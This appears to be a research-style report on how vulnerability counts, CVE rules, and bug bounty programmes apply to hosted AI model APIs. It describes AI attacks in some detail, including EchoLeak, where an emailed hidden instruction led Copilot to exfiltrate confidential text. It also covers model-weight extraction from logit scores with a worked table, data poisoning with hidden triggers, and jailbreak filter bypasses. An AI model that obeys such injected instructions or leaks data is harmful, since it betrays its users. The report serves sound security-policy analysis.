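Counts are more informative when they compare two periods in the life of one product, because much of the code carries over and the vendor's publication policy may not change. Even so, early results were discouraging. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for years, however many its developers fix.

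Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* tested this on OpenBSD, whose developers had long given priority to security. They collected 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years from May 1998 and checked old versions of the source code to find when each flaw was introduced. They could then track the flaws in a fixed body of code, the version at the start of the study. That version already contained 87 of the 140 flaws (62%). Since 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed since the start, old code was not obviously worse than new code.

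Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The decline was slow, however. Half of the original flaws that were found took more than two and a half years to find.

Ozment and Schechter then tried seven models from reliability engineering, which use the lengthening gaps between discoveries to estimate how many faults remain. The one that performed acceptably estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been found, which would leave about 42 undiscovered, and that the rate of discovery had fallen from one every 20 days to one every 42 days.

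If that is right, people can use published data to estimate how many flaws are present, a number vendor B's customers had no way to learn. But the estimate assumes that people searched about as hard at the end as at the beginning. If half the researchers had lost interest in OpenBSD in 2002, reports would have fallen in much the same way. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that vulnerability reports do not record how many people looked, for how long or with what skill, so they could not adjust for effort or skill. A fit by one model out of seven is also weaker evidence than a fit by a model they had picked in advance. And they forecast further reports, not attacks.

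OpenBSD may not be typical either. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* describes a study of many projects in which security bugs did not consistently rise or fall from version to version, though some projects had strong upward or downward trends.

### Dividing by lines of code

Larger programs have more room for flaws, so researchers often use vulnerability density, the number of known flaws per thousand or million lines of code. This measure can be erratic. OpenBSD averaged 6.6 reported flaws per million lines, but the new code in version 2.4 had 33 and the new code in version 2.9 had 1.8. A change in how careful the developers were is unlikely to explain an 18-fold difference. Version 2.4 added OpenSSL and a program for managing encryption keys, which probably attracted people looking for flaws, while renamed files inflated the line count for version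 2.9. Across eight versions, Ozment and Schechter found no statistically significant correlation between the amount of new code and the number of flaws in it. The coefficient was 0.53, and eight versions are too few to rule out a relationship.

Using 22 years of data, Shi and colleagues found that vulnerability density fell almost continuously across OpenBSD's releases, and Firefox's also fell between 2011 and 2020. New code did not improve in this way in either product, which suggests that the gains came from repairing old code rather than writing better code. Some of the apparent decline must be false, because half of OpenBSD's flaws lasted more than 477 days before they were fixed, so the latest releases always look cleaner than they will a few years later.

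Shi and colleagues also compared the two products over their first nine years. Firefox's density was nearly ten times OpenBSD's for most of that time, and they concluded that Firefox is more vulnerable. They concede that Firefox has more users and so attracts more attention from attackers and researchers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also pays people who report vulnerabilities. Firefox is probably the riskier of the two, since it runs code from any website, but the densities don't measure how much riskier, because nobody knows how much harder people searched it for vulnerabilities.

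### AI-assisted discovery in 2025 and 2026

A product's vulnerability counts can be compared over time only if people search for vulnerabilities at a steady rate, and AI has made that rate much less steady. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 new CVE records for 2025 and 18,247 for 2026 by mid-April, up 27.9% on the same period a year before. In February, FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecast 50,000 for all of 2026. By April, the analyst Jerry Gamblin expected 70,135. That month, Anthropic gave 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in testing.

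AI accounts for only part of the growth in CVE submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). The rise began well before such models existed. More organisations can also assign CVE identifiers now, with 502 CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) by the end of March 2026.

At a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026), some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many of the reports were duplicates or well-written accounts of flaws that did not exist. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that models can overstate severity when asked directly for a score, and may do better if they rate each CVSS component against its definition. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security looked for an effect of AI in the publication records of individual CNAs and saw signs of recent growth. Edwards advised against relying on anecdotes, because people still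 have to check a finding before it becomes a CVE record.

When a vendor uses AI to find a larger share of its flaws and fixes them, a higher count goes with a safer product. Suppose vendor A uses a new model to find, fix and publish 30 of its remaining 60 flaws. Its count rises from 40 to 70, and 30 flaws remain. If vendor B cannot afford the model and finds nothing new, its count stays at 10 and it still has 360 flaws, which attackers can now look for with similar tools. Such unequal access is a real concern. Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom told the forum that the strongest models require money and infrastructure that many organisations and researchers lack.

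### The cutback at the National Vulnerability Database

NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 vulnerability records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

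On 15 April 2026 NIST announced that it would no longer try to analyse every record. It now gives priority to three groups:

- known exploited vulnerabilities in the catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", which an executive order defines by features such as privileged access to networks.

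Other new records still appear in the database, but NIST does not schedule them for analysis unless a user asks and resources allow. It treats the backlog from before 1 March 2026 the same way. This is a sensible use of analysts' limited time, since attackers use only a small fraction of published flaws, but it makes the database a worse source of vulnerability counts.

NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where a CNA had already supplied one. Severity-weighted counts that used NIST's scores now have to switch partway through 2026 to scores that often come from the vendors themselves. For a vendor whose ratings match NIST's only about half the time, the total could shift without any change in the product. Raw counts could shift too, because many people find a product's flaws by searching the product lists that NIST adds. These searches miss records without those lists,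 so the number of vulnerabilities in a product outside the three groups could appear to drop suddenly in the spring of 2026.

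## Vulnerability identifiers for hosted models

Very few CVE records concern a hosted model API itself. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, by the security company Expel, tracks 50 records for Anthropic's Claude products. It places all of the exposure in tools that let the model act on a computer, such as Claude Code, a programming assistant that customers install on their own machines. None of the records concern the API. The API may have had no serious flaws, or it may have had some that never received an identifier. To tell which is more likely, a customer has to know what the CVE rules cover and how each provider applies them.

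### What the CVE rules require

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules distinguish obligations (MUST), recommendations (SHOULD) and options (MAY). Most of the rules relevant to hosted models are recommendations, so providers have considerable discretion.

Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA must not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services, on-premises software, AI or machine learning. So a provider can't refuse an identifier merely because the flaw is in a hosted model. It can still refuse for another reason, for instance that the flaw did little harm and customers don't need to take any action.

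Rule 4.2.2.2 recommends disclosing and numbering harmful flaws, as well as flaws that call only for "risk assessment" by someone other than the supplier. The second category matters a lot for hosted services. Suppose a bug lets some customers read other customers' prompts for a week before the provider fixes it. Customers have nothing to install, but a hospital that uses the API has to work out whether patient records leaked. On a natural reading, the rule recommends that the provider publish and number the flaw but doesn't require it.

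Under Rule 4.1.6, however, CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific flaw. Antivirus software is an example of such a technique, since it misses some viruses. The input and output filters on a hosted model fit the description just as well.

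A supervising body, which the program calls a Root, reviews any refusal by a provider to number a public flaw. Rule 4.2.1.2 also covers refusals documented in advance, so a published policy against numbering some kind of flaw counts as a refusal. If the Root decides the flaw is a vulnerability, it must have another CNA number it within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

The process is different while a flaw is still secret. If the provider accepts that the flaw exists but chooses not to assign it an identifier, the person who reported it can ask a "CNA of last resort" to assign one. If the provider denies that the flaw is a vulnerability, the reporter has to go through a dispute procedure. Neither route covers flaws that a provider finds and fixes without disclosing them.

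### The tag for hosted services

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must tag a CVE record "exclusively-hosted-service" when every known product in the record exists only as a fully hosted service. It must not use the tag if the flaw also affects software that customers run themselves. The tag would therefore apply to a flaw in a provider's key-checking gateway but not to one in an open-source serving program, even if most people encountered that program through hosted APIs.

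The rules define the tag only by where the product runs, so customers may still need to act on a tagged vulnerability. If a flaw in a hosted gateway exposed customers' API keys, for example, the record would carry the tag, but every affected customer would need to replace its keys. People sometimes take the tag to mean that customers need do nothing, and Kovacs's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* describes Google as using it that way.

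The tag lets researchers count flaws in hosted services separately from flaws in installed software, but the count depends on each provider's willingness to create the records.

### How providers apply the rules

In its CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) commits to assigning CVE IDs to flaws in software that it distributes, including those that users must act on. It "will generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". It assigns IDs only to flaws that are important and exploitable, and not to misconfigurations or to fixes that only add another layer of defence. The policy does not cover jailbreaks, hallucinations or policy bypasses.

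The policy probably doesn't break the rule against refusing on grounds of technology, because the word "generally" allows exceptions and OpenAI could say that it decides by whether customers have to do anything. The policy would be harder to defend if OpenAI applied it to a server-side flaw that had exposed customers' conversations, since those customers would need to assess their risk. The exclusion of misconfigurations is also broader than the rules suggest, because they recommend treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities.

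The policy covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. If OpenAI hired more engineers to search its code and they found flaws before outsiders did, the policy would cover fewer flaws and the public count could fall. That drop would reflect better security, but the count would also fall if outsiders stopped looking.

A flaw like the one PromptArmor found in OpenAI's log viewer would ordinarily get no identifier under this policy, because it was in a web page that OpenAI hosts. Once PromptArmor had published the flaw, the current rules would have let a Root review the refusal to assign an identifier. But someone would have had to request the review, and few people have much reason to do that for a flaw the provider has already fixed.

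*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026. Its scope as a CNA covers software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. "Services" includes the hosted API, but scope determines only which flaws a CNA may assign identifiers to. The rules also require each CNA to publish guidance on how it assigns them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) predates the designation by 17 months and does not mention CVEs. It invites reports of technical flaws, including misconfigurations, in any internet-facing Anthropic system. Both the policy and Anthropic's bug bounty terms of May 2026 direct jailbreak reports to a separate safety address.

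GitHub had earlier assigned identifiers to flaws in Anthropic's software. One entry in the National Vulnerability Database describes a Claude Code flaw that GitHub gave a severity score of 7.1. Automatic updates delivered the fix and Anthropic forced old versions to update, so customers had about as little to do as they would after a repair on a server. The flaw still adds to Anthropic's vulnerability count, whereas an equally serious flaw in OpenAI's servers would probably not add to OpenAI's.

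The identifiers an AI company assigns may be for flaws in other firms' products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a trial that would let AI companies assign identifiers to flaws their models find in other firms' software.

The large cloud companies publish more vulnerability identifiers. Kovacs reports that Microsoft began assigning CVE identifiers in June 2024 to cloud vulnerabilities that require no user action, and that Google Cloud followed later that year for those it considers critical. Amazon Web Services has also issued identifiers for flaws in its cloud products. All three sell access to AI models, so differences between their CVE counts and OpenAI's would reflect publication policies as much as security. Under Google's policy, a moderate flaw that requires no customer action could still go without an identifier.

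### NVIDIA's argument about models and applications

NVIDIA argues that vulnerability identifiers should be assigned to the software around a model and almost never to the model itself, and it compares hostile prompts to SQL injection. In that attack, someone types database commands into a website's search box, for example, and the website passes them to the database. The database runs the commands as designed, so the fault lies with the website. By the same reasoning, a model that follows a hostile prompt is also working as designed, and the fault lies with the software that passed the prompt on.

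NVIDIA applies this reasoning to several kinds of attack. It attributes the theft of weights to unrestricted queries or overly detailed outputs, which are faults in the service. When a model reveals its training data, the remedy is also outside the weights, in measures such as monitoring queries. Some model files run malicious code when a program loads them, but converting the file to a safer format removes the danger, so the identifier belongs to the loading software. NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberate poisoning of training data, because an attacker who plants a hidden trigger during training produces a particular set of bad weights that people can identify and stop using.

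Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record that the program's AI working group, which was drafting a playbook on when to assign identifiers to AI flaws, also thought that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on vulnerability disclosure, quotes the security firm Adversa AI making a similar point about an attack that hides instructions in encrypted text and gets an AI agent to decrypt and obey them. The firm said that every control on this attack is in the software around the agent.

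Red Hat, which supplies AI models to its business customers, instead rates the severity of security flaws in the models themselves on a four-point scale. A flaw that lets attackers read or change other users' data without any user interaction is "Critical", and one that lets them overload the model through its API is "Moderate". Poisoning through hostile fine-tuning is only "Low", although it is the one case in which NVIDIA thinks an identifier for a model may be justified. Red Hat agrees with NVIDIA about harmful content, which it classes as a safety issue and not a vulnerability.

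The comparison with SQL injection is imperfect because language models have no equivalent of the method that prevents it. A web programmer can send the database its commands and the user's text separately, but, as Zhou and colleagues pointed out, a language model receives instructions and documents in one sequence of tokens. An application developer can limit the damage from a hostile document but can't reliably stop the model from obeying it. Placing the whole fault in the application wrongly assumes that its developer can fix it.

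NVIDIA's other main argument, that an identifier is uninformative if every model is open to the same attack, is also weaker than it seems. Under the CVE rules, when many products inherit a weakness from a shared specification that can't be used securely, one identifier covers them all. A general susceptibility of language models isn't a specification, so the rule does not strictly apply, but it shows that a widespread flaw can still warrant an identifier.

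NVIDIA's argument mostly favours assigning identifiers to flaws in hosted APIs. The provider sells the model together with its gateway, filters and output controls, so it runs the surrounding software where NVIDIA says the vulnerabilities are. A provider that doesn't want identifiers assigned to its API's flaws therefore needs a different justification.

### Four hard cases

EchoLeak was a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An attacker sent an employee an email that contained hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, obey the instructions and place confidential text in a web address, which the employee's browser loaded without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and gave it the identifier CVE-2025-32711. *State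 of AI Vulnerability 2025* (Jordan, 2025) lists it as an AI command or prompt injection.

This is the easiest of the four cases under the rules, because an outsider could obtain someone else's data, which is a loss of confidentiality. Part of the attack was bypassing a filter for injected instructions. Rule 4.1.6 suggests that this step alone would not have been a vulnerability, but the complete route from email to stolen data was. NVIDIA's argument leads to the same result, because the identifier is for Copilot, not the language model inside it. Under OpenAI's policy, however, a similar flaw in a hosted assistant would generally receive no identifier, so the same attack could increase Microsoft's count but not OpenAI's.

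A timing leak from a shared prompt cache is less clear-cut. It harms confidentiality only slightly, because the attacker must already have a good guess about how someone else's prompt begins. Providers can prevent it by keeping each customer's cache separate. If a feature can be offered securely, the rules require an identifier for each known vulnerable implementation, provided a CNA has decided that the flaw is a vulnerability and that it will become public. The audit by Gu and colleagues found caches shared between users at seven providers, so it could have produced seven identifiers. It could also have produced fewer if several providers ran the same caching software, or none if all of them followed OpenAI's practice on server-side flaws.

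Caches that separate organisations but not the users of one developer's product are harder to classify. The rules allow a CNA to decide that a default setting is not a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known. OpenAI documents its default and the way around it, so the company could reasonably decline to issue an identifier even under a generous policy, though it is less certain that most developers know about the setting.

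*Model extraction* covers attacks that the rules would treat differently. The one by Carlini and colleagues relied on the way a language model produces its scores. The last layer is a table of numbers with a row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by a list of internal values to get that token's score. Take a tiny model with four tokens, two internal values and these rows:

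| Token | Row | Score if the internal values are (3, 1) | Score if they are (1, 2) | Score if they are (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| D | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 11 |

An attacker who sees only the scores can infer that the model has two internal values, because the third column of scores is the sum of the first two and any further column will also be some combination of them. In the scores, C always equals A plus B, and D always equals twice A plus B, which reveals the table itself up to a choice of coordinates. Real models have thousands of internal values and far larger vocabularies, but the same algebra works if the attacker collects enough scores. Log-probabilities are these scores minus a constant that is the same for every token, so they reveal nearly as much. The APIs returned them for only a few top tokens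 at a time, but some also let customers raise the score of chosen tokens, so an attacker could bring any token into the list.

There is a good case for giving this flaw an identifier. It exposed part of a secret file, it came from a particular combination of API features, and providers could fix it without retraining the model. A provider might reply that it had documented those features and that they worked as intended. But the rules allow CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities as circumstances change, for example when faster computers make a once-acceptable cryptographic algorithm insecure, and the discovery of the attack would be such a change.

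Attackers can also copy a model's abilities by collecting millions of ordinary answers and training another model on them. No single feature causes this, since the API is meant to answer questions. The provider can look for suspicious patterns of use, but this detection technique is imperfect, and the rules advise against assigning identifiers to ways around such techniques. Two attacks that are both called model extraction would probably receive opposite decisions about whether to assign an identifier.

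Jailbreaks have the weakest claim to identifiers under the rules. A user who gets a forbidden answer by asking for a scene in a novel has found a gap in a filter already known to be incomplete, which would probably not qualify. Another jailbreak might produce the same answer because the filter reads only the first 20,000 characters of a prompt. That is a specific implementation flaw, so it could qualify under the exception in rule 4.1.6.

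It is less clear whether the rule covers a model's trained refusals, which are not exactly a detection technique. The program's definition of a vulnerability includes behaviour that violates "an explicit or implicit security policy", and a provider's promise that its model won't help to build weapons might count as such a policy. Under the rules, CNAs should also assign an identifier if they still can't decide after a good-faith effort. These provisions support a reasonable argument for giving identifiers to serious jailbreaks, but most CNAs would probably give more weight to the recommendation against assigning them to bypasses.

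Even if CNAs agreed to assign identifiers to jailbreaks, they would have trouble counting them, because it is often unclear whether two jailbreaks can be fixed separately. A jailbreak may have thousands of rewordings, and a round of retraining may stop only some of them, along with unrelated jailbreaks. Since CNAs should assign a single identifier when in doubt, the number of identifiers would be a poor measure of how many ways there were to defeat the model.

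### Counts of "AI CVEs"

Several companies publish counts of AI-related CVEs, but they define the category very differently. Jordan, who writes for the security firm Fluency Security, searched the National Vulnerability Database for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations. Security Magazine's *Report finds 1,025% rise in AI vulnerabilities, many tied to APIs* (2025) gives results from the API security company Wallarm, which used a far wider definition. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts flaws in language-model tools, servers that connect models to outside services, and older machine-learning and graphics-chip software. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* repeats Trend Micro's figure for the previous year. Expel tracks the products of 50 vendors.

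| Source of the count | Period | AI-related CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 2024 | 4 |
| Wallarm | 2024 | 439 |
| Trend Micro | 2024 | about 1,600 |
| Jordan | part of 2025 | 13 |
| Trend Micro | 2025 | about 2,130 |
| Expel | all records tracked in 2026 | more than 1,250 |

The highest count for 2024 alone is about 400 times the lowest. Jordan accuses Wallarm of labelling almost any flaw near an API as an AI vulnerability. The complaint has some merit, since 99% of Wallarm's 439 records are linked to APIs. But it isn't obvious how Jordan decides what counts as an AI vulnerability either. Jordan's 2025 list includes two flaws in a chatbot plugin for WordPress and one in ASUS AI Suite 3, a utility for adjusting computer motherboards that has little to do with language models. The list has 14 identifiers in 13 rows, because one row contains two.

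The summary of Expel's article gives 82 records for LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, but the detailed profile gives 55. Discrepancies like this matter less than the definitions, but they could reverse a ranking of similar products.

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) classifies about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 using a system of AI agents that Maugeri built. One agent proposes a classification and another criticises it. The system sorts each record into one of three groups. *Non-AI* covers everything unrelated to AI, *AI supply chain* covers conventional flaws in software that AI systems depend on, and *adversarial AI* covers attacks on the AI itself. The system then matches the adversarial records to a NIST taxonomy of such attacks.

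About 1.57% of the records (roughly 2,000) concerned AI. Supply-chain flaws accounted for 1.05% of all records, and adversarial flaws for 0.52% (about 670). Maugeri found that disclosures of adversarial flaws increased from 2024 onwards, but some categories in NIST's taxonomy still had few records. Such attacks may be rare in practice, or the people who discover them may not request identifiers or may not receive them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it starts from published records.

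The smaller percentages are also sensitive to classifier errors. The study classified about 126,000 of the records as unrelated to AI. If the classifier wrongly placed 0.5% of that many records in the adversarial group, it would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the group contains. The split between supply-chain and adversarial flaws is therefore less reliable than the large sample might suggest. Trend Micro's figures for 2024 and 2025 alone add up to about 3,700, well above Maugeri's total for the whole period, so the two clearly use different definitions of AI.

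None of these totals measures hosted model APIs. The ten products that Expel profiles account for 770 of its records, and most of these products are open-source tools that people install or host themselves, such as the workflow builders n8n (161 records) and Langflow (121). Flaws in these tools can hurt a company that builds on a hosted model, but they are not flaws in the model's API. Expel found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of the AI records it tracks.

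### What a count of zero means

*Policy Pulse* reports that CISA told federal agencies in August 2026 guidance that "the CVE program is not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities." For example, CISA said that flaws in web applications often come from the unique configuration of one service and don't qualify for an identifier, and that some exploitable configurations of login and identity systems don't qualify either. A hosted API is a web service whose safety depends heavily on checking API keys and keeping customers separate, so these exclusions cover some of the failures its customers would most want to know about.

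How much a zero is worth depends on the provider's policy. Suppose provider A found and fixed 10 serious server-side flaws last year and provider B found and fixed 50. If each flaw had an independent 2% chance of receiving an identifier, the chances of a zero would be:

A: 0.98^10 = 82%

B: 0.98^50 = 36%

If a customer saw a zero without knowing which provider it came from, it would be about 2.2 times as likely to have come from A as from the other provider. If server-side flaws never received identifiers, both providers would have a zero every year and the customer would learn nothing from it. If each flaw had a 50% chance of receiving an identifier, A would have a zero only about once in 1,000 years, so a zero would be strong evidence that a provider had found few or no serious flaws. Even then, the customer would not know how many flaws remained undiscovered.

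OpenAI's policy is close to the second of these situations for its API. The word "generally" leaves some chance of an identifier, but nobody outside the company knows how large that chance is. Anthropic has been a CNA for only a few months, so a count of zero identifiers is weak evidence of how it treats server-side flaws. It said in late November 2026 that it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An "issue" may be much less serious than a vulnerability, and many of these may have had nothing to do with the API, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many identifiers are missing. It does show that a provider can do a lot of security work that doesn't appear in the CVE record.

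The count also ranks providers poorly when most of them have no identifiers. If none of the 20 providers in a test has an identifier for its API, every pair is tied and the C-statistic is 0.5, regardless of which providers are later breached. If only a few have identifiers, they may be the providers most willing to publish vulnerabilities, and the count would then rank the most open providers as the least secure.

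Changes in a provider's count of vulnerability identifiers would be informative only if its policy for issuing them stayed the same. If OpenAI adopted Microsoft's practice, its count could rise from zero within weeks even if the security of its servers did not change. A customer would need several years of records under the new policy, and some idea of how hard people were searching for vulnerabilities, before a fall in the count could suggest that the API had become safer.

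## Disclosure policies and bug bounties

Flaws in hosted APIs seldom get public identifiers, so a customer might judge a provider by how it treats people who report flaws. A disclosure policy is a provider's published rules for reporting vulnerabilities, and a bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays for valid reports. Anyone can read the policy and the bounty terms, but few people outside the company can inspect its servers.

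### What there is to measure

Suppose a researcher notices that changing one number in an API request returns another customer's file. To report the flaw, the researcher needs a contact address, which many companies publish in a standard website file called security.txt. The researcher then checks the scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw that the provider accepts reports about.

Researchers also face a legal risk, because opening a stranger's file may break the law or the provider's terms even if they only want to report the flaw. A safe harbour is a provider's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. OpenAI's 2024 rules on Bugcrowd offered one, but required researchers who came across other people's data to stop testing, report it at once and delete all copies. Researchers also had to keep the details of a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorised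 their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. The promise also covered research on model behaviour, although OpenAI rarely paid for it.

When someone reports a vulnerability, both the provider's reply time and its fix time are worth measuring. Fix time is more closely related to security, because attackers can use a server-side flaw until the provider repairs it. Reply time mostly shows whether someone is reading the reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days but sets no deadline for fixing the flaw.

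Fix time matters more when other people are likely to find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as the reason for shortening the company's wait before publishing flaws it finds in other organisations' software. From January 2027 the wait falls from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. If attackers had a 0.1% chance each day of independently finding a reported flaw, they would find it within 90 days 9% of the time and within 30 days 3% of the time. If AI tools raised the daily chance to 1%, the figures would be 60% and 26%. These deadlines don't apply to flaws that outsiders report in Claude, so they don't show how fast Anthropic repairs its own API.

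Average fix times can mislead, even without manipulation, when they leave out flaws that are still open. If a provider has fixed eight of ten reported flaws in five days each and left the other two open for a year, the average for fixed flaws is five days. Including the open ones at their current age raises it to 77 days. The share of serious flaws fixed within 30 days, counting open ones as failures, would be a better measure, but it requires the provider to publish its records.

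Figures for bounty payments are easier to find. Providers advertise their maximum, which they pay for few reports. In 2024 OpenAI's ordinary range was $200 to $6,500 and its maximum was $20,000. The total a provider pays out is no better a measure of security, because it rises with the number of people looking and the price per flaw as well as with the number of flaws.

The last feature is publication. If a provider publishes each finding after fixing the flaw, outsiders can at least see what kinds of flaws people reported and how long the fixes took.

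### The study of 264 AI vendors

Piao and colleagues measured many of these features across the industry. They took vendors from nine lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research company, and looked for reporting channels in security.txt files, on bounty platforms and through web searches. About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy but offered no payment, and 8% gave little more than a contact address. The researchers found no channel for the other 36%.

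The study's main percentages have very different denominators:

| Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting channel | 96 of 264 vendors | 36% |
| Policy mentions AI flaws | 48 of 264 vendors | 18% |
| Model extraction in scope | 9 of 10 policies that address it | 90% |
| Prompt injection in scope | 10 of 14 policies that address it | 71% |
| Jailbreaks in scope | 3 of 11 policies that address them | 27% |

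The 18% is a share of all vendors sampled, including those with no policy. Among the 168 vendors with some disclosure channel, 29% mentioned AI flaws. The 90% for model extraction represents only nine policies, about 3% of the sample, so it does not mean that nine in ten vendors accept such reports.

A vendor may fix an AI flaw even if its disclosure policy doesn't mention such flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had a policy like this but still patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system accepted reports of it. A vendor that excludes "prompt injection" might therefore accept a report of the same attack if the researcher describes it as a leak of customer data.

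The classification seems fairly reliable. Two of the researchers independently coded 100 of the 422 passages about AI, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- *Proactive* vendors (46, or 17%) tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine actively encourage reports, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Another 29 add AI to their ordinary rules, and eight, including OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate channel without payment.
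- *Silent* vendors (115, or 44%) have a channel but do not mention AI flaws. For 49 of them, the bounty platform that hosts the policy has its own category for AI flaws, so a researcher can file a report without knowing whether the vendor will accept it.
- *Restrictive* vendors (103, or 39%) are the 96 with no channel and seven that refuse reports about AI.

The "restrictive" label is harsh for a small company that has never written a policy. OpenAI's placement is also out of date, because the company opened a bounty programme for some AI safety problems in March 2026, after the period the study covers.

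The study then compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. It linked 320 incidents up to December 2024 to 47 vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, failures and limitations of AI systems 25%, and misinformation 15%. The categories closest to the technical flaws covered in disclosure policies made up 29%, but that figure includes systems that were merely unreliable, so the share involving an attack must be lower.

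Piao and colleagues see a possible mismatch between the problems vendors ask researchers to report and the problems that become public. The comparison is limited as evidence about security, because a chatbot that insults someone makes the news, while a provider may fix a leak between customers without telling anyone. Piao and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They compared kinds of problem and did not test whether vendors with better policies had fewer incidents.

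### Current programmes at four providers

OpenAI runs separate programmes for security flaws, safety problems and one kind of jailbreak. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that critical flaws in core products, including the API platform, now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. Exceptional ones earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for good reports and loyalty. The midpoints of the payout ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI's total payments could therefore rise sharply in 2027 even if researchers found no more flaws than in 2026.

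OpenAI's safety programme pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn, a journalist at DIGIT. Besides prompt injection, it covers agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of proprietary information about its models' reasoning, and ways around account bans. Staff can move reports between the safety and security programmes, so the number of reports in each depends partly on how staff sort them.

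OpenAI runs a private bounty programme for universal jailbreaks, limited to biological risks (OpenAI, 2026). In July it doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its classifiers and extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Payment is on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Accepted researchers get free access to a version with the same model and classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced live service. An earlier round, which tested an unreleased system, offered up to $15,000, and *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* raised the maximum to $25,000.

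These private programmes probably produce some of the best evidence about how often skilled people defeat the safeguards, but customers can't see it. Participants in Anthropic's programme can't disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. This secrecy is reasonable when the subject is biological weapons, but it means that customers who hear of no successful jailbreaks can't tell how many there were.

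Google opened a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the maximum reward as $20,000, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists it as $30,000. Bonuses probably explain the difference. By then, Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products.

Reports conflict on what Google's programme covers. SecurityWeek reports that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems. But *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack were in scope, and only content violations were handled elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that Google pays for an injection that affects someone's account or data, but not for one that only produces bad text.

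Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives a practical reason for excluding jailbreaks. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. Anthropic and OpenAI partly avoid this problem by paying only for universal jailbreaks and testing them on fixed challenges.

Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study by Piao and colleagues, mostly to adjust rewards. It publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws, with unusually specific definitions. For example, it describes an adversarial perturbation as an input that reliably produces a "highly unexpected output". Researchers can therefore predict fairly well how Microsoft will judge a report, which they can do with few other vendors.

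All four companies have a reporting channel and pay for reports of at least some AI flaws, so a checklist limited to those features would give them the same score. Their published rules mostly omit the differences that might matter, such as how fast each company fixes serious flaws.

### Flaws that affect several companies

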